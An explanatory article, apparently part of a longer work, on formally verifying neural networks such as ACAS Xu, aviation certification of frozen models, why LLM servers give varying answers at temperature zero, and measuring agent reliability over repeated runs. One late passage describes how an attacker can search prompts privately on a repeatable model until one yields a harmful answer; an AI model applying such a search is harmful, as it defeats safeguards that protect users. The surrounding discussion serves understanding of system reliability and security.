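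### Deterministic but hard to predict

The networks use no random numbers and keep no memory between uses. The previous advisory only determines which network runs. A given network therefore always produces the same scores from the same five numbers, at least on the same hardware and software. Anyone with a copy of a network can run it to find out what it will advise in one particular situation.

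Predicting the network's advice for a whole class of situations is much harder. The lookup table has a finite number of entries, which engineers can check one by one. The network also gives advice for every situation between those entries, and nobody chose that advice. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests can't rule out bad advice between the tested points.

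A tiny change in the input can also change a neural network's answer. Katz and colleagues took five arbitrary situations for one network and checked whether changing each input by at most δ could change the advisory. In two situations, a δ of 0.05 was enough to change it, but 0.025 was not. In the other three, the advisory stayed the same even at 0.1.

Such a flip is a fault when it happens in the middle of a region where the advisory should stay the same. Some flips are unavoidable, because "clear of conflict" has to change to "weak left" somewhere, and close to that border any network will switch after a very small change in its inputs. To rule out the faulty flips, engineers need to show that the advisory stays the same across the whole region.

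### How a proof covers a region

Here is an invented network with one input, x, and two units, a and b:

```
a ← max(0, x − 1)
b ← max(0, x − 1.5)
y ← 4a − 8b
```

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between 0 and 3. Tests at 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0, 0, 0 and −4, so all four pass. A verifier works through the on and off states of the units instead. Once we fix those states, y is a straight-line function of x, and its largest value is easy to find:

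| Unit a | Unit b | Possible x | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 to 1.5 | 4x − 4 | 2 |
| On | On | 1.5 to 3 | 8 − 4x | 2 |
| Off | On | None | | |

The requirement is false, because x = 1.5 gives y = 2. The table proves, for every x in the range, the weaker requirement that y never exceeds 2. This includes the infinitely many values of x that nobody will test.

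The ACAS Xu requirements have the same form with five inputs. One of them covers an intruder that is close and flying straight at the aircraft:

```
distance             1,500 to 1,800 feet
direction            within 0.06 radians of straight ahead
difference in heading  at least 3.10 radians (π is exactly head-on)
own speed            at least 980 feet per second
intruder's speed     at least 960 feet per second
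```

For every input in this region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The verifier searches the region for a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement. If it exhausts the search without finding one, the requirement holds.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far too many for any verifier to list. Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, delays choosing whether each unit is on or off. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It starts from values that may break some of the units' rules and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same unit five times. It also tracks each unit's possible range, because a unit whose sum is positive throughout the region must be on. The researchers often found that after Reluplex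 had split on about a tenth of the units, these ranges settled the rest.

This shortcut doesn't always work. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any puzzle of a well-known hard type into a question about a network. So probably no method is fast for every network, although a long enough search will answer every such question. By contrast, no method can solve the halting problem for every program, however long it runs.

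### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, including these:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 hours |
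| Intruder close and head-on: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | |

The refutation in the second row arose because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which in effect meant that the requirement was wrong. The refutation in the fifth row exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, which had also shown up in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

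The head-on proof covers only about one part in 40 million of a network's input range, so 1.5 million random tests spread evenly over that range would probably all miss the cases it covers. But at those speeds, two aircraft at the same height would meet in less than a second. The proof doesn't cover the earlier part of the encounter, when a turn would help more. Reluplex ran out of time on the requirement in the last row, which covers the network's entire input range.

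The proofs also cover only the network's scores. Engineers would need a second proof that following the advisories keeps aircraft apart, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. They used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed. They measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they accept that this doesn't fully guarantee the results.

### How far verification reaches in 2026

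Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest where 13 tools competed on 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The ACAS Xu networks are still among them, but the time limits for the 186 main ACAS Xu questions now add up to only six hours.

Most of the leading tools rely on *bound propagation*, which carries ranges through the network layer by layer. In the two-unit example, x runs from 0 to 3, so a runs from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 1.5. From these ranges alone, y could be as high as 4 × 2 − 8 × 0 = 8. That bound is correct but far too loose, because a and b depend on the same x, and a can't be 2 while b is 0. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, therefore carries straight-line formulas through the network instead of bare ranges. If the result is still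 too loose, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one, running many at once on a graphics processor. In the example, we can split on unit b. When b is "off", a is at most 0.5, so y ≤ 2. When b is "on", y = 8 − 4x, which gives the same limit.

The networks in the contest vary enormously in size:

| Network | Fitted numbers | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 input numbers |
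| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements |
| Two image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of 1/255 in every colour value of a small image |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and a whole image |

VGG-16 is slightly larger than the smallest version of GPT-2, but comparing their sizes is misleading because each question about VGG-16 concerns only small changes to one picture, and many of the network's units stay on or stay off across all those changes. A question about every possible photograph of a dog would be much harder, and nobody can write down the range of pixel values that contains exactly those photographs.

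The two image transformers better show how far the methods are from handling language models, which use the same basic design. Transformers contain multiplications and exponentials as well as on/off units, so a verifier can't split them into a finite number of straight-line cases. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these questions, deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and three attention heads (the parts that combine information from different places in the input). The networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The smallest GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, has twelve layers.

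Verifiers are programs too and can be wrong. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that there is no counterexample is harder to check, so the organisers accept it unless another tool finds a counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a requirement holds when it has only done sampling and optimisation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

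Rounding also remains a problem, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact while the deployed network rounds them. The same network may give different results on different software when an input is very close to the border between two answers. The organisers made their verdicts repeatable by fixing one software version as the reference, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no verdict on a borderline case holds for every implementation.

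### Adding noise to obtain a guarantee

For larger networks, another approach is to add random noise. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). *Randomised smoothing* turns any classifier into a new one that works like this:

1. Make many copies of the input, and add independent random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
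2. Run the original network on each copy.
3. Return the class that comes up most often.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to the input that is shorter than

R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable stays below with probability p. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

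The noisy copies form a cloud around the input, and 90% of the cloud lies in the region where the network answers A. An attacker who shifts the input shifts the whole cloud. The worst case for A is a region with a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. For 90% of the cloud to lie on A's side, that boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the cloud's centre. The attacker therefore has to move the input by 0.64 before half the cloud crosses the boundary and A loses its majority. If A's region has any other shape, the same shift moves less of the cloud out of it.

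The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 49% of the test images, their smoothed classifier gave the right answer with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5.

In practice p_A has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. If 300 noisy copies all give the same class, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p_A is at least 99%, which for σ = 0.5 means a radius of about 1.16. The rule's conditions hold because the program generates the noise itself, as Miller-Rabin generates its own bases.

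A radius of 0.64 is quite small for a picture. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to that radius could change one value by 0.64, or all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input by only 0.0016 each, which is less than half of one of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The theorem also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if the smoothed classifier reliably mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer too.

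### Why neither method covers an agent

Large language models are thousands of times larger than any network in the competition. Even if verifiers became fast enough to handle them, somebody would still have to specify which properties to prove.

For ACAS Xu, a range of distances and speeds has a plain physical meaning, but a range of numbers around the sentence "delete the old logs" does not. The competition's sentence classifier works on 30 numbers that represent a sentence, so a proof about it covers a region of those numbers. Engineers must show separately that the sentences they care about fall inside the region and that others don't. Smoothing has a similar difficulty. A version for text could drop words at random, and a theorem might then cover attacks that change up to a certain number of words. But an attacker who writes a web page can add whole paragraphs, and a single "not" can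 reverse a harmless instruction.

The required output is no easier to define than the input. Checking that "the score for 'clear of conflict' is not the lowest" only involves comparing five numbers, but "do no damage" doesn't describe a region of the model's output, because the same command may be routine on a test database and disastrous on the live one. Whether it does damage depends on the state of the company's systems and what people need from them.

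Some verification tools can handle a network that acts repeatedly, provided engineers can describe how its surroundings respond. In one set of competition problems, the tools must determine whether a controller keeps a small flying drone stable. To make this tractable, the α,β-CROWN team used a second small network to represent the drone's physics, and the whole problem has only 275 fitted numbers and six inputs. Nobody has comparable equations for how an agent's web pages, colleagues and servers respond.

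### What aviation guidance says about frozen models

Aviation authorities are starting with learned software that stays the same once it is in service. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, whose numbers are fixed, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The FAA will at first approve only learned AI. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, also focuses on a static model. According to the paper, changing the hardware or software that runs the model also means the developer must work out which parts of the safety case to redo.

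SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation. Their committee's slides on a draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit its first issue to non-adaptive models that developers train offline on labelled examples. According to the slides, a deployed model "is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This resembles Daniels and Tudor's view that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0. But the slides also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and "error acceptance", which only makes sense if a qualified model still gets some inputs wrong. The two statements are compatible if the first is about whether a model meets its requirements and the second is about how many errors those requirements allow.

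A frozen neural network of the kind the draft covers is deterministic in the usual technical sense. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, is therefore wrong about such networks when it describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the difference better, writing that a network's logic comes from correlations in data but its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. They add that code coverage, a standard test measure, stops being useful. Developers of ordinary flight software have to show that their tests exercise every part of the code, but a single test can do that for a neural network.

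Freezing a model therefore isn't enough to get it approved for the most critical jobs. Aviation software has assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 initially excludes levels A and B for models trained on labelled examples, because there is little operating experience and some methods for showing compliance don't exist yet. For models trained without labels, it allows only level D for airborne equipment. The draft joint standard also excludes levels A and B. These limits sensibly apply even to repeatable models, because repeatability was never the main difficulty.

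The first approvals concern functions much less critical than collision avoidance. Collins Aerospace chose a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed on what evidence would be acceptable for this network at level D.

The rules are still changing. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) describes as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. In a further draft of its concept paper, released for comment, EASA (2026) adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that may operate with no human present. The committee had aimed to publish the joint standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

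## One question sent to a language model a thousand times

Language models, like the aviation networks, are usually frozen before customers use them, and at temperature zero the decoder draws no random numbers, but the same question can still get different answers. In September 2025, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes a test on Qwen3-235B, a model that anyone can download and run. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and it wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

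All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have split into at least 72 later. When the researchers changed how the server adds up numbers, all 1,000 answers were identical.

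### Why the order of addition matters

Computers keep only a limited number of digits for most fractional numbers, and they round after every operation. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4, 3 and 3. The exact total is 1,240.

```
One after another:   1,230 + 4 = 1,234, rounded to 1,230
                     1,230 + 3 = 1,233, rounded to 1,230
                     1,230 + 3 = 1,233, rounded to 1,230

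In pairs:            1,230 + 4 = 1,234, rounded to 1,230
                         3 + 3 = 6
                     1,230 + 6 = 1,236, rounded to 1,240
```

In the first order, rounding removes each small number as it is added. In the second, the two 3s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to change the total.

Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives), added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. The errors in a language model are larger, because many models store their numbers in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits.

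### How other people's requests change an answer

A server could still add the numbers in the same order every time, but it usually doesn't, because it groups many customers' requests into a *batch*. Computing the next token for the whole batch at once makes much better use of the server's graphics processors (GPUs). Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size keeps changing.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show how batch size affects a sum. A GPU with two cores must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If there is only one request, the GPU keeps both cores busy by having one compute a + b and the other c + d, and then adds the two results. If there are four requests, each core takes two of them and adds each request's numbers one after another. With the numbers above, a request would get 1,240 when it is alone and 1,230 when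 it shares the GPU with three others. The difference depends on how many other requests there are, not on what they contain.

A difference in rounding usually has no effect on the text, because the most likely token scores well above the next one. It can change the text when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose "Queens" scores 21.503 and "New" scores 21.501. If a different order of addition lowers the first score by 0.003, the decoder picks "New". *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Yuan and colleagues, who found that the two leading tokens were a fraction of a percentage point apart at the points where answers diverged.

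Once two answers differ by one token, the model is continuing a different text in each, so they soon diverge. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again with about six arriving per second. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. But after the first differing token, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

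The split of 992 to 8 therefore reflects how often the server happened to use batch sizes that changed which phrase the model produced, not the probabilities the model assigned to the two phrases. Another day's traffic could produce a different split.

### Why random finishing order is not the cause

People often attribute the variation instead to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish their parallel calculations. If the GPU adds each result as it arrives, the order of addition changes from run to run. That would be a race condition, like the one in the Therac-25.

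Some GPU routines work this way, including one common in training, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculations that produce a language model's text normally don't. Programmers either give each core a complete sum to work out or combine the partial sums in a fixed order, and lose very little speed by doing so.

Two tests in the post support this. In the first, a GPU multiplied the same two tables of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. In the second, the GPU multiplied one row of a table alone, then multiplied it together with 2,047 other rows. Each number in the result was a sum of 4,096 terms that could each be as large as a million, and the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. Repeating either calculation gave the same numbers, so the difference came from the number of rows and not from chance.

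The server as a whole is therefore deterministic, because the same requests processed in the same batches always get the same answers. It is nondeterministic for each customer, because the answer also depends on other requests, which the customer can't see or control. As with the Python function that sets its own seed, the classification depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Setting a seed wouldn't help, because it fixes only the random draws. Switching to ordinary processors wouldn't help either, because they also handle requests in batches.

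### Always adding in the same order

The most direct remedy is to make the routines *batch-invariant*, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the example with two cores, the GPU would always add in pairs, even when four requests give both cores enough to do. This takes longer because the GPU can no longer pick the fastest method for each batch.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much repeatability slows the server on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The ordinary server needed 26 seconds. The first repeatable version needed 55, and a better routine for one part of the model reduced that to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) misreports both experiments. It attributes the 1,000 identical answers to Qwen3-8B and reports a 61.5% loss of throughput. In fact 61.5% is the increase in time,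 from 26 to 42 seconds, so the server handled about 38% fewer requests per second.

The developers of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models, added these routines within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% and compares it with the earlier 61.5%. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different workloads, and SGLang's own slowdowns ranged from 24% to 55%. The new mode worked in LMSYS's tests. With one type of prompt, 50 trials in the normal mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while the repeatable mode always gave one. SGLang also ties the random draws to a seed for each request, so answers can be repeatable at temperatures above zero. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower.

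A similar program, vLLM, has a batch-invariant mode too, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes as a beta version.

With this method, one request for repeatable output slows down every other request in the batch. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 required repeatable output, the whole batch used the slower routines, and the rate fell to 415.

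### Checking afterwards, or padding the batch

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, lets the server work at full speed and corrects the occasional wrong token afterwards. For a request that needs repeatable output, it does the following:

1. Generate a fixed number of tokens, such as 32 or 64, in the ordinary way.
2. Recompute the same stretch in a separate pass that always has the same size, and therefore always adds in the same order.
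3. Keep the tokens up to the first mismatch, put the recomputed token there and discard the rest.
4. Continue from that point.

The customer sees only tokens that have passed the check. Recomputing is much faster per token than generating, because the server already has the whole stretch of tokens and can process it at once instead of one token at a time. When one request in 11 needed repeatable output, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. When every request needed repeatable output, the server had to regenerate at most 11% of the tokens.

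Zhao and colleagues keep the batch size constant instead. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in batches of 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. This works because most fast GPU routines treat every place in a batch alike when the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues replaced or restricted the few that don't. CoRun handled 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits large jobs that keep the batch full. When only one request was active, padding the batch to more than 64 places made CoRun slower than the batch-invariant mode.

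The two groups got different results for LLM-42 when every request needed repeatable output. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's repeatable mode on all but one workload, where it was 6% slower. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. They used different models and loads, and each group's system did well in its own tests, so a company choosing between the systems would have to test them on its own traffic.

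Zhao and colleagues also found that LLM-42 threw away 18% of tokens with Qwen3-8B but 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest that a tiny rounding difference may send a token to a different sub-network, which does a different calculation altogether.

### Different processors

These methods all work only if the requests run on the same kind of GPU. On another model of GPU, the software may choose a different routine that adds numbers in a different order. The units that multiply tables of numbers also round in ways that Nvidia doesn't document and that change between generations. Cooper and colleagues' routines avoid those units. They use only operations whose rounding is fixed by an international standard, in an order that depends only on the sizes of the tables.

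In seven test calculations, the new routines gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia GPU. LayerCast, an earlier method that reduces rounding errors by keeping more digits, did so in none of them. Its differences were so small that they seldom changed a token, but the method couldn't guarantee that they never would. The new routines cover the multiplications that make up most of a model's computation. Other parts, such as the attention calculation, could still vary between GPUs.

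Large models run on several GPUs at once, and the number of GPUs also affects the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses that problem.

Cooper and colleagues also found a cause of differing answers that was unrelated to arithmetic. The standard template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so test runs on either side of midnight used different prompts. This made up to 37.6% of the answers appear to depend on the GPU.

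### Proving that a server is repeatable

Besides varying the batch size, a busy server may cut a long prompt into chunks whose length depends on the traffic, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same words. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines repeatability for the whole system. If the model and the server's configuration are fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws must get exactly the same scores at every position, whatever else the server is doing.

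They then tested existing servers against this definition. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the scores matched to the last bit:

| Server and model | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt cut into chunks (of 90) | Text read instead of written (of 384) | Stored results reused (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal mode, Llama 3.1 8B | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
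| SGLang, repeatable mode with Triton routines, Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant with FlashAttention 3, Gemma 3 4B | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Vosti, either model | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

The third column of numbers compares the scores a model computes while writing a text with those it computes when given the same text as a prompt. A mismatch in any column means only that the scores differ, and most such differences would not change the text. Also, vLLM does not list Gemma 3 among the models on which it has tested its mode. Even so, the results show that a "deterministic" setting may cover some kinds of variation and not others.

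Qin and colleagues wrote a server, Vosti, and a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition. Vosti chooses its routines at startup and never changes them in response to traffic. It reuses stored results only after checking that every earlier token is the same. The first part of the proof shows that the server always passes the right inputs to the GPU routines, and the second shows that those routines add numbers in the same order in every batch. The first part takes about 65,000 lines to cover 14,000 lines of code. The proof assumes that the GPU and its compiler behave as described. Vosti generates tokens 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's repeatable mode.

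Vosti's proof covers less than the ones for ACAS Xu, which concerned the advice the networks give. It does not establish whether the scores are right. Qin and colleagues write, "A consistently incorrect implementation can still be deterministic." A server that returned zero for every score would satisfy their definition.

### What customers of commercial services can control

Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own machines can use these methods. Customers of a hosted service depend on the provider, and Anthropic's customers can no longer even set the temperature to zero on several recent models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* states that the temperature for that model, released in June 2026, must be 1.0 or left unset. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*,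 for Claude Sonnet 5. A program that requests temperature zero from either of these two models through OpenRouter will therefore get ordinary random sampling.

Some older models still have a temperature setting. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 mention requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a non-default temperature. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation between answers, though it never guaranteed repeatable output on a shared server. Customers using models without the setting have lost this option, but they can still save each answer and reuse it when the identical request comes up again.

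### What repeatable output is good for

Repeatable output is most useful for finding faults. If the same prompt always gives the same answer, developers who see a different answer after a software update know that the update caused it. They can also rerun a failure with extra logging, as FoundationDB's developers do with their simulator.

Consistent arithmetic can also make training steadier. In reinforcement learning, one program has the model write answers, and another adjusts the model according to how good the answers were and how likely the model was to write them. If the two programs round differently, they assign different probabilities to the same tokens, and the second program is in effect learning from the answers of a slightly different model. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model this way without any correction, its performance collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly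 when both programs used identical arithmetic, and also when the arithmetic differed but a standard statistical correction was applied. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a training run with matching arithmetic on a small Qwen model, and LMSYS reports two complete runs with identical results throughout.

Repeatability may also help auditors. A saved log shows what a company says its model answered, but if the model is repeatable, an auditor can run the prompt again and check that the model gives that answer. This requires the exact text, the same version of the model, the same software and usually the same kind of GPU. Hatta argues that outsiders should be able to reproduce a model's training as well as its answers, because nobody can audit a very large model by reading its numbers.

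Making the answers repeatable does not make them more accurate. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both versions of the 103rd token were right and there was no error to correct. If the model had learned the wrong birthplace, such as Boston, a repeatable server would have returned Boston 1,000 times. Under the rule of three, those 1,000 answers would count as a single test.

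Identical answers can also hide how close a decision was. On a repeatable server, the model would always write "Queens" even though the two tokens were nearly tied, and a user might mistake this consistency for certainty. An extra comma in the prompt could reverse their order, just as small changes in the input reversed the advice of an ACAS Xu network. Developers would learn more about how firm an answer is by rewording the question than by repeating it.

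Repeatability can help an attacker, as it did with GMP's primality test. Someone who can run the same model with the same settings can try thousands of prompts in private until one produces a harmful answer, then count on that prompt working elsewhere. Random sampling would make the prompt fail some of the time, but this hardly hinders an attacker who can try again.

If a server is repeatable, a company can run a prompt once, read the answer, and know what the model will output the next time it gets exactly that prompt. This is useful for a fixed set of prompts, such as standard questions that staff have reviewed in advance. It doesn't help with a prompt that nobody has run yet, even one that differs from a reviewed prompt by a few words. An agent receives such prompts all the time, because every tool result changes the prompt.

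## Customer-service agents given the same task repeatedly

An operator with a repeatable server still doesn't know how often an agent will get a task right. Researchers find out by giving the agent the same task several times and counting its successes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind, in which the agent works for an invented online shop or airline. The agent has 13 to 15 tools, most of which read or change records in a database, and it must follow a written policy on matters such as refunds and baggage.

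A second language model plays the customer. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can make either the return or the exchange, but not both, she wants whichever saves her more money. The agent may phrase its messages as it likes and look things up in any order. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer the necessary figures.

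The database tools are deterministic, and Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0. They set the simulated customer's temperature to 1, so the agent faces a slightly different conversation each time.

### All attempts or at least one

Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k") and compared it with an older one, pass@k ("pass at k"):

```
pass^k = the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed
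pass@k = the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds
```

Both are averages over all the tasks in the test. With k = 1 they are the same number, the ordinary success rate.

Two hypothetical agents show why the distinction matters. The *erratic* agent has a 0.8 probability of succeeding on each attempt at any task, independently of its other attempts. The *steady* agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest.

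| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one attempt | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997 | 0.80 |

A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish these agents. With two attempts per task, the steady agent gets the same result both times on every task, while the erratic agent succeeds once and fails once on about 32% of tasks.

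Only the erratic agent gains from retries. If a programmer asks it for code and can reliably check the result, five attempts will almost always produce a version that works. The steady agent will fail the same tasks every time, but its operator can learn which tasks those are and send them to a person. The operator can't do this with the erratic agent, because it may fail at any task.

Retries are also less useful in customer service than in programming, because a failed attempt may already have changed something. The shop in τ-bench allows only one exchange per order. In one test, a customer wanted to exchange two items, but the agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, exchanged one first, so the customer couldn't exchange the other.

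To estimate pass^k from n attempts at a task, c of them successful, we work out what share of the possible groups of k attempts contains only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts, four of the ten possible groups of three attempts contain no failure, so the estimate for pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the observed success rate would give 0.51, but that method overestimates on average when n is small.

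### Real agents fall between the two

GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight of eight attempts, was below 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had the same 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it always solved or always failed each one. So it must have been reliable on some tasks and inconsistent on others.

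Newer agents show the same mixture at a higher level. *E-Bench* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on multi-step tasks that require exact changes to a product's data, with three attempts at each task. From its figures for pass^3 and pass@3 we can work out how often the results were mixed:

| Model | Succeeded all three times | Succeeded once or twice | Never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 58.8% | 28.8% | 12.4% |
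| GPT-5.5 | 57.6% | 25.4% | 17.0% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest average success rate, 73.8%. An agent with a 73.8% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the task, would have succeeded all three times on only 40% of tasks. Three successes are weak evidence that an agent is reliable at a particular task, because an agent with a 90% chance of success would still succeed three times in a row 73% of the time.

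*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the success rate on one attempt. The ratio is 1 if the agent solves at least one task and always gets the same result, success or failure, when it repeats a task. Tasks that the agent never solves don't affect the ratio. Kimi-K3's ratio on E-Bench is 0.80.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the broadest study of repeated runs. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Its tasks came from GAIA, which has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and from τ-bench. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. According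 to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the checked tasks, some of the faulty answer keys required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's own policy.

The researchers ran each task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so the remaining variation would come from other sources, such as the changing batch sizes that led to 80 different answers to one question. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, don't let users set the temperature, so the researchers left them on their default settings. GAIA also uses the live web, which can change between runs.

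To measure whether an agent gets the same outcome each time, Rabanser and colleagues calculate the share of successful runs for each task, p̂, and average this quantity over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

With five runs, a task can contribute one of three values:

| Successes in five runs | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

The steady agent would score 1, and the erratic agent would score 0.49 on average. An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave 0 to every task whose results were not all the same. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the correction and gives new scores.

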